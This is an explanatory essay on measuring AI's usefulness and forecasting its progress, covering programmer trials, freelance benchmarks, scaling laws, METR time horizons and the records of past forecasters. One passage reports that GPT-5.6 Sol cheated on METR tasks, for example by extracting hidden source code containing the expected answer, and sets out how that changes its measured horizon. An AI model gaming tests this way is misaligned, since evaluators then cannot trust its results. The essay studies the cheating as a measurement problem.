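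How reliable a system has to be depends on how long it takes to check its work. Suppose a person needs 60 minutes to do a task, can check the system's attempt in 15, and has to do the task herself if the attempt is bad. Using the system takes her 15 + (1 − *r*) × 60 minutes on average, where *r* is its success rate, so it saves time whenever *r* is above 25%. If checking takes 45 minutes, the system has to succeed more than 75% of the time. These thresholds assume she always spots a bad attempt. If she might miss a mistake as serious as a drug overdose, even a 99% success rate may be far too low.

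### Speeding up part of a job

A perfectly reliable system can still save little time if it does only a small part of a job. By Amdahl's law, a program that does a tenth of a job instantly makes the whole job only 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as fast. If a doctor spends a tenth of her time on diagnosis, a diagnostic program can save her at most that tenth. It could still be worth having if it made better diagnoses, a benefit that Amdahl's law doesn't cover.

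The law also assumes that people go on doing the same mix of work. Kwa uses a more general formula for AI researchers, who may change what they do when coding becomes cheap. If a share *p* of the job becomes *s* times as fast, it is:

gain = [*p* × *s*^(σ − 1) + (1 − *p*)]^(1/(σ − 1))

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of the faster work can replace the rest. At σ = 0, it can't replace any of the other work, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.5, doing a tenth of the job instantly gives a gain of 1.23, compared with 1.11 at σ = 0. If σ is 1 or more, the gain has no upper limit. A doctor can't set a broken leg by making extra diagnoses, so her σ is close to 0. A researcher who can run ten quick experiments instead of planning one carefully has a higher σ. Kwa tests a range of values because nobody knows the right one for AI research.

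### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars gave impressive demonstrations long before anyone could sell rides in them. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon University van steered itself for about 98% of a roughly 2,850-mile trip across the United States, while researchers worked the pedals. Ten years later, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA. No vehicle had finished the previous year's race.

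Such rapid progress encouraged people to name dates. *Business Insider* forecast ten million self-driving cars by 2020, and Elon Musk claimed in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the next year. In 2020, Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a small driverless service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona. Tesla's taxis began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the car.

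The remaining 2% was the hard part, largely because it consisted of rare events. Showing that a car handles them also takes a lot of driving. If a car causes deaths at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without one is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *n* reaches 3/*r*. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did this calculation in 2016. A fleet would therefore have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

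The same reasoning applies to any demonstration. Twenty flawless tasks in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%.

Less serious crashes are more common, so researchers can compare them sooner. Waymo and its collaborators studied 56.7 million miles of driving up to January 2025 and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it published its methods and crash data. Early in 2026 the company reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

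The service is dependable within limits. Waymo chooses the areas it serves, and people at a remote centre respond when a car requests guidance. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights in much of San Francisco, and cars sent so many requests that the responses came late. Cars stopped in the streets, and Waymo suspended the service. The forecasters who promised millions of driverless cars by 2020 were badly wrong about the date and the number, but anyone who concluded in 2020 that driverless taxis would never work was also wrong.

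### Randomised trials with programmers

Programming is the job in which people use AI most heavily, and it has the best field evidence. The strongest design is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which people or tasks get AI, so that the two groups are alike on average. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an early trial in which programmers had to write a simple web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, took 56% less time than those without it. But a simple web server is an unusual assignment for a working programmer, and language models' training data probably included many examples of one.

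Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR used real work instead in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they already planned to do, each of about two hours. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Because the tasks were fixed beforehand, nobody could look more productive by splitting one into several.

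The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so some slowdown was likely but its size was uncertain. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. This gap is probably the trial's most lasting result, because it weakens claims about productivity that rest on people's impressions.

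The slowdown applies to a narrow case. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, and only 44% had used the main AI tool before. The projects had over a million lines of code and strict standards. Becker and colleagues warned that the result didn't mean AI was useless elsewhere, or that later models would fail in the same setting.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut the time spent on tasks by 18% for the ten people who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished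 none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

The missing tasks are probably the ones on which AI helps most, so the true time saving was probably larger. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% for tasks on which the programmers had expected AI to help a lot. But no reanalysis can recover the tasks that people never submitted. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some of the same people.

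### A company that set out to double its output

Once nobody will work without AI, researchers have to rely on ordinary records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technical head announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their productivity within a year. He chose to measure productivity by the number of *pull requests*, which are packages of changes that a programmer submits for others to check and add to the product. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

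The company didn't reach the target until the tenth month. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. About 12% came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use.

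This estimate is less secure than one from a randomised trial because people chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and busy developers may use more of it because they are busy. When the researchers compared adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, the gain shrank to between 14% and 18%, and neither figure was significant at the usual 5% level. They argue that these methods miss an effect that grows over time, which is plausible, but the range of estimates is wide. The gain was also much larger in code bases created since 2022 (44%) than in older ones (12%, which could be chance). That fits the slowdown in METR's first trial, where the projects were old and large.

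When people are given a target, they may raise the number without doing more work. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting up work would have made it smaller, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the researchers couldn't measure what the added code accomplished.

Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, as AI programs took over much of the checking. The proportion of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, which is mildly reassuring, but that measure doesn't count faults that nobody has found yet. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a separate analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through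 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by people.

The company's spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, which is still small compared with a programmer's salary. Because the company paid for unlimited use and was keen on AI, He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to the industry average.

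### From written code to used software

A pull request is only a step towards something a customer can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the later steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. The study matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been equally active in the same week one year earlier, because many people who seemed not to use AI in the current year might have been using it privately. The table gives the estimates for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

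| What the researchers counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

The reported gain for the same people in the same study could be over 1,600% or only 30%, depending on whether someone quotes the first row or the last. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to *weak links*, meaning that each stage also needs human work, such as reviewing changes or deciding what to release, which AI had sped up much less. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, so extra code is a poor substitute for review.

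Their model limits how much extra code can raise output. If 1% more code initially gives 0.5% more output at the next stage, and human effort there stays the same, then at an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 even unlimited code can multiply that output by at most (1 − 0.5)^(−1/3), or about 1.26. The limit disappears if AI also takes over the human work at the next stage. Agents that write whole pull requests are an early step in that direction, as is automatic review at the company with the doubling target.

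The researchers also looked at whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores but had changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four, and a larger share of them had hardly any users. We can't tell from the data whether the additional apps were poor or people need time to discover good ones. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where AI may well help most.

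### Faster work and more valuable work

Even a programmer who finishes everything sooner may not produce much more of value, because she will take on tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of her data. This counts as a large time saving because the display would have taken her far longer without AI, but she would never have built it then, and her project hardly needs it.

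A measure of speed can also understate AI's value, because AI may let someone do valuable work that she couldn't have done at all without it.

Self-reports of value are also doubtful. METR surveyed mostly people it could reach and persuade to take part, and only about 2% of those it emailed did. It looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

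### Freelance projects

A more direct test is to give an AI system a job that somebody once paid for and ask whether the customer would have accepted the result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 such projects, most from freelancers on the website Upwork. They include animated advertisements, architectural plans, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. For each project, three evaluators compare the AI system's work with the professional's and vote on whether it is at least as good. They agree about 94% of the time. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI system's work passes this vote.

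The best system managed 2.5% in October 2025, which is six projects out of 240. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the commonest faults at the time. The work was of poor quality in 45.6% of the failures and incomplete in 35.7%, with videos that broke off early or files that were missing. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 6.3%. (The Decoder reported an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5.)

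Part of this rise is due to the harness. At launch, each system had a budget of $30 per project. Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a separate AI critic that sent poor work back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved the results but didn't publish by how much. This setup is reasonable for measuring what AI can do at its best, since a business could use the same tools, but it means the sixfold rise overstates how much the models alone improved.

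A customer couldn't hand over 15.8% of her freelance work to a system with a 15.8% success rate, because she wouldn't know in advance which projects would succeed. Someone would have to check them all. If every attempt used up the $150 limit, each accepted project would cost about $950 in computing, more than the $633 average cost of commissioning a project. Most attempts stay below the limit, so the true figure is lower, and it will fall if models get better or cheaper. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients, which is among the hardest parts of a freelancer's job.

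The Center for AI Safety tried to save money by having an AI agent judge the results, but the agent was far too lenient, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its three-dimensional model of the room was malformed. A judge had to open the model in the right program to notice this, which AI agents still did badly. Any claim that an AI system does professional work should therefore state whether people or another AI system judged the work.

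Success on the index didn't fall as the projects got longer. This is consistent with the calculation for 100 steps, because a project that takes a person longer doesn't necessarily take a machine more steps. Across such varied work, the kind of task also matters more than its length. Models finished some illustrations and programs in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but failed to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled musician could have written down quickly. Programming tasks are more alike, so their length is a better guide to whether a model will succeed. This is why METR can describe a model by the length of task it completes at a 50% or 80% success rate.

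### How quickly the studies go out of date

The date that matters in a study is when people used the tools, which can be a year or more before the study appears. The tools in METR's first trial dated from February to June 2025, and by February 2026 METR thought programmers were probably getting more speed from AI than it had found. Citing the trial's 19% slowdown today as a fact about AI repeats the mistake of the researchers who kept citing a reading test from 2017. The study by He and colleagues came out in July 2026, but its data end in April and begin before most of the developers had used AI at all. The July results on the Remote Labor Index were two months old when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

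An old result isn't necessarily too low, however. People learn to use the tools, but reviewers get tired, and code that nobody read carefully may cause trouble years later. R1's maintenance costs took most of a decade to become clear, and no study of today's coding agents has run for nearly that long.

The methods also become harder to use as people come to rely on AI. A trial needs people who will work without AI, and METR is running out of them. One participant compared going back to working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same set tasks, though set tasks would bring back some of the artificiality of the web-server trial. Demirer and colleagues avoid the problem by using the previous year's programmers for comparison, but that will stop working once the previous year's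 programmers are AI users too.

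## Checking an extrapolated trend

Studies of AI tools describe systems that are months or years old, so people usually predict next year's systems by extending the trend in a measure that has been rising. This works if the measure tracks what they want to predict, one stable cause has produced the rise, and there is reason to expect that cause to continue. A good fit to past data guarantees none of these conditions. Children's heights between ages four and ten lie close to a straight line, but extending that line to age thirty would predict adults more than two and a half metres tall.

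### Forecasts from computing power

Muehlhauser found three forecasts of something like human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec made two and the AI scientist David Waltz made the third. Both men estimated how much computing the human brain does and projected when computers would match it.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, which detects edges and movement, a job he knew how to program. He thought a computer would need about a billion operations a second to match the retina, and he multiplied that by 10,000 to cover the whole brain. The result was ten trillion operations a second, a speed he expected supercomputers to reach by 2010.

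Computers reached the projected speed soon after 2000, and by 2010 the fastest was more than a hundred times faster. Human-level AI didn't follow, because nobody knew what program to run. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, recognized this problem in 1963. Muehlhauser quotes him as writing that even with ten billion circuit elements, his figure for the neurons in a brain, "we would, by no means, know how to connect them up".

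Moravec was still partly right, since slow chips held back many-layered neural networks for decades. But a forecast based on hardware alone gives at best the earliest date human-level AI could arrive, and only if the estimate of the brain's computing power is right.

### Scaling laws

A *scaling law* relates computing power to something a model actually does. A language model gives each possible next token (word fragment) a probability, and its prediction error is large when it gave a low probability to the token that came next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their average error:

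error = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text. *E* is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every word that people write. *A* and *B* are constants. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so more computing power allows a bigger model, more text or both.

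The researchers found α to be about 0.34 and β about 0.28. To halve the part of the error that depends on model size, a developer needs a model almost 8 times as big. Halving the part that depends on data takes about 12 times as much text. Progress along such a curve is predictable, but each further halving requires increasing the model size or amount of text by the same factor again.

The formula doesn't predict which abilities a model will have, because the error is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in ten thousand is the answer to a sum. If a model learns arithmetic and the probability it gives those tokens rises from 10% to nearly 100%, its average error falls by only about 0.0002, out of a total of around 2. So two models with almost the same error may differ in whether they can add.

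Steady improvement can also look like a sudden jump, because errors add up over the steps of a task. If a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, raising a model's accuracy per token from 80% to 95% raises its success rate from 11% to 60%. One could predict this jump because the task has such a simple structure, but hardly any useful work does. Developers also now train models by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful attempts at a task, and a law about predicting text doesn't cover the skills models gain this way.

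### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, the non-profit behind the programmer trials, tracks completed tasks instead of prediction error. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times most tasks by paying professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them, then taking the geometric mean of the successful times (for one hour and four hours, this is two hours). For the rest, it relies mainly on expert estimates.

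A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This β is unrelated to the β in the scaling law. The success rate is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, and the model usually finishes much faster. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. Someone who knew the project might need far less.

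METR draws an exponential trend through the horizons because it fits much better than a straight line. But the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential, and small differences in the early data would lead to very different estimates of where the curve levels off. The good fit is therefore weak evidence that growth won't slow later.

### From five hours to a working month

In January 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. A working month of 167 hours (10,020 minutes) is 31 times as long, or almost exactly five doublings. METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, five doublings would take about 440 days from the model's release in November 2025, so the horizon would reach a month in February 2027. At 207 days per doubling, which is within the six to seven months METR gives for the long-run trend, five doublings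 would take about 1,030 days, and the horizon would reach a month in September 2028.

Much of this difference comes from the choice of starting year. The same January post gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 196 days for all models since 2019. A shorter period reflects a recent change of pace more clearly but contains fewer models. METR had also revised its set of tasks, which shortened the post-2024 doubling time from 109 days to 89. The new tasks alone made the forecast date about 100 days earlier.

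Uncertainty about Opus 4.5's own time horizon matters less. METR's 95% interval for it runs from 170 to 729 minutes. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it would reach a working month between about 340 and 520 days after the model's release.

Two outside analyses checked the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and for people who failed a task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which would shift the forecast by about 107 days at the fast pace. The pseudonymous analyst could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time.

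*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that some doublings are much easier than others. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes. The 89-day trend therefore starts in the easier range, which probably explains part of its speed. The five doublings from Opus 4.5 to a working month are all above that range.

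### Weaknesses at the long end

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. After a 20% cut, reaching a given horizon takes about a third of a doubling more, which makes the forecast date about a month later at 89 days per doubling.

Other choices had larger effects. METR (2026) tried several on Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was 11 hours and 59 minutes. When METR altered the data so that the model had solved every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were better. This happened because a few failures on trivial tasks flatten the whole fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses the 50% line further out.

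When METR left out public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them. Also adjusting for noise in the human times brought the horizon to a little over 5 hours, though METR is very unsure of that adjustment. Together, the two adjustments lower the estimate by only about 1.2 doublings, or less than four months of progress at the fast pace. Errors of this kind can mislead someone comparing two models, but they hardly matter to a forecast that spans years.

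The choice of success rate matters more. At 80% success, Opus 4.6's horizon was only about 70 minutes, which leaves a month-long horizon seven doublings away, compared with fewer than four at 50%. For work that nobody can check easily, even 80% is too low. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, according to METR (2026), whose whole suite has 228.

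Only 31 of those tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of the 31. No task takes longer than 30 hours. METR has warned on its tracking page since May 2026 that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, and a working month is more than ten times that. The tasks are also self-contained, whereas most months-long projects involve working with others. METR concedes that it has no right answer to whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need regular feedback from a manager. So well before the trend line reaches a month, the measure stops tracking whether AI can do projects of that length.

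The trend also covers only some kinds of work. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. If both grew at the same rate, the screen-based horizons would stay five to seven doublings behind.

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon depends on how METR counts such attempts:

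| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Doublings left to a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3.9 |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1.2 |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given | none |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is right if the question is whether the model did the work. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours may be too low. METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Because METR relied partly on the trend to interpret Sol's result, that result isn't independent evidence that the trend has continued.

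### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch assumes that each model has a single ability *C*, that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and that the model's score is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))). It then fits *C*, *D* and *a* to all the published scores. Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks, so the index can continue after any one benchmark saturates.

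The units of Epoch AI's index mean nothing by themselves. GPT-5 scores 150 because Epoch AI set the scale that way. To interpret a higher score, people convert it into another measure. Naam's rule of thumb, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that about five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. He also reports that Benjamin Todd, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. But the rule comes from the models METR has tested, so a conversion can't confirm METR's trend, and there are no tasks of 30 to 40 hours to check it against.

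METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic's speed-up since October 2025 also comes from Anthropic's version of the index. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes METR's wider judgement that the true speed-up is between 1.3 and 3 times and that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of it.

The acceleration is visible mainly in models the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

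The cause is harder to establish. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Naam replies that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change. Both sides may be right, since a company can spend more on staff and experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The data also cover only about a year at one company, which makes them weak evidence for a new trend line.

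### Benchmark tasks and tasks at work

Naam mainly objects that the trend lines show performance on benchmarks rather than at work. OpenAI and Google have published their models' success rates on tasks their own staff assign, grouped by task length. He calculates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after correcting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes long at Google. The 80% horizons converted from the Epoch index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

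Part of this gap comes from how task length is defined. Someone who knows a project may do a task up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR timed, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company. If the gap stayed constant at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would trail the benchmark by only about 15 months at 89 days per doubling.

Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If so, the two horizons are growing at different rates, and extending one trend is a poor way to predict the other. But a few months is a short period, and staff probably give models harder work of the same length as the models improve, which would hold the success rate down. His conclusion that current models fall far short of their benchmark horizons in real work is well supported,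 but the slower growth is less certain.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage, reports that growth was still exponential on tasks a computer can grade. The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

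Models' judgement is improving as well. METR's staff rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. But these staff ratings don't give a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### The case for continuation

Extending benchmark trends has worked fairly well over short periods. Epoch AI describes a survey in which 421 people, mostly fairly new to AI work, forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath test was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, partly because some of them hadn't extended the existing trend. Their revenue forecast was much less accurate. They expected three leading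 AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

People who expect growth to last longer or speed up point to AI's growing role in AI research. METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, although Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. The blogger thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, less than a year away. The researcher Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but has become only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating.

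### The case for slowing

The oldest worry is that developers will run out of text. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the supply of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Under the scaling law, if developers train bigger models on the same text, the models' error approaches a floor. Developers can get around this by generating text with models or by reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. It is much less clear what would replace human text in other subjects.

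Electrical power and chips also set limits, though perhaps distant ones. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI judged in 2024 that by 2030 a company could train a model with about 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4, with power and chip supply as the tightest constraints. Money may run out sooner. Ben Cottier and colleagues, also in 2024, found that the cost of training the leading models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, a training cost of $100 million grows to about $8 billion in five years and more than $600 billion in ten. Spending growth has to slow eventually, unless revenue from the models grows at a similar rate.

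Reinforcement learning may have given AI progress a temporary boost. While it took up a tiny part of the computing budget, companies could increase it tenfold at little cost. Once it takes up a large part, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The philosopher Toby Ord added in 2025 that reinforcement learning is inefficient, because a model may work for hours and learn only whether it succeeded or failed, whereas it gets feedback on every token when predicting text.

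AI's contribution to research could outweigh all of these limits if the feedback is strong enough. Suppose each unit of progress made by people lets AI add *r* units, each of which lets it add another *r*, and so on. The total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below 1. At *r* = 0.5 the total is 2, so AI doubles the rate of progress, but the rate then stops increasing. Progress keeps speeding up without further help from people only if *r* is 1 or more. A measured doubling at Anthropic is therefore compatible with feedback too weak to sustain itself.

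This is a simplification, because *r* can change. It may rise as AI systems take over more of the work, or fall as easy improvements run out. Davidson divides the feedback into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. He thinks the doubling shows that the first link is stronger than he had believed. He also thinks it rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would already have stopped any speed-up. Such a shortage could still occur later, and some improvements may appear only when developers train larger models.

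Long-range forecasts are very sensitive to these assumptions. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, bases its forecasts on time horizons and allows each doubling to be easier or harder than the last. METR points out that reasonable changes to this setting move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to guide the choice.

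## Checking the record of forecasters and sceptics

When the data leave a date uncertain by two decades, people fall back on trusting the forecaster. A good record is a reason for trust if the forecasts had dates, the forecaster said how sure she was, and someone else graded the results. Most of the famous AI forecasts meet only the first condition.

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the accuracy of forecasts stated as probabilities. It is the average of the squared differences between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 90%, 70% and 20%, and only the first happens, her squared errors are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.18. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50%, which takes no knowledge, scores 0.25, so she did somewhat better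 than that. Nearly all of her penalty comes from the 70% forecast, because squaring gives much more weight to confident mistakes.

Brier scores are comparable only when people have answered the same questions. In a desert where it rains one day in twenty, anyone who gives a 5% chance of rain every day will score 0.0475 without knowing any meteorology.

### The four predictions of 1957

Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) is the text of a speech that Herbert Simon gave to the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of it, including a warning that there were still very few successful programs of the new kind. After the warning, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years.

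The first prediction was that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. In 1967, at the end of that period, MacHack VI became the first program to play against a person in a tournament. It earned a rating of 1400, which the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* equates with a good high-school player. The prediction took forty years to come true. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, according to *Communications of the ACM*.

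Simon also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In the mid-1960s a program called SAM V, guided by a mathematician, helped prove an open result in algebra, but the result was minor. A better candidate is the Robbins conjecture, a question from the 1930s that a program at Argonne National Laboratory settled in 1996. However, people had posed the question, so the program supplied only the proof.

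The third prediction was that critics would accept computer-written music as having considerable aesthetic value. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and Simon said a competent judge had found the result interesting. In 1967 critics still mostly treated such music as a curiosity. Simon didn't say which critics or how much value, so it is hard to tell whether or when the prediction came true.

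The last prediction, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote in full, was that most theories in psychology would become computer programs or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". During the 1960s, many psychologists did begin to describe the mind as an information processor. But most theories of personality, child development or mental illness looked nothing like a program in 1967, and they still don't.

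Simon was wrong on all four by his own deadline. If he had put 80% on each, his Brier score would have been 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50% every time. After Deep Blue's victory, which came forty years after the predictions, he said that thirty years instead of ten was a rather small error, as Gobet recalls in *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*. In an email exchange about the predictions (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

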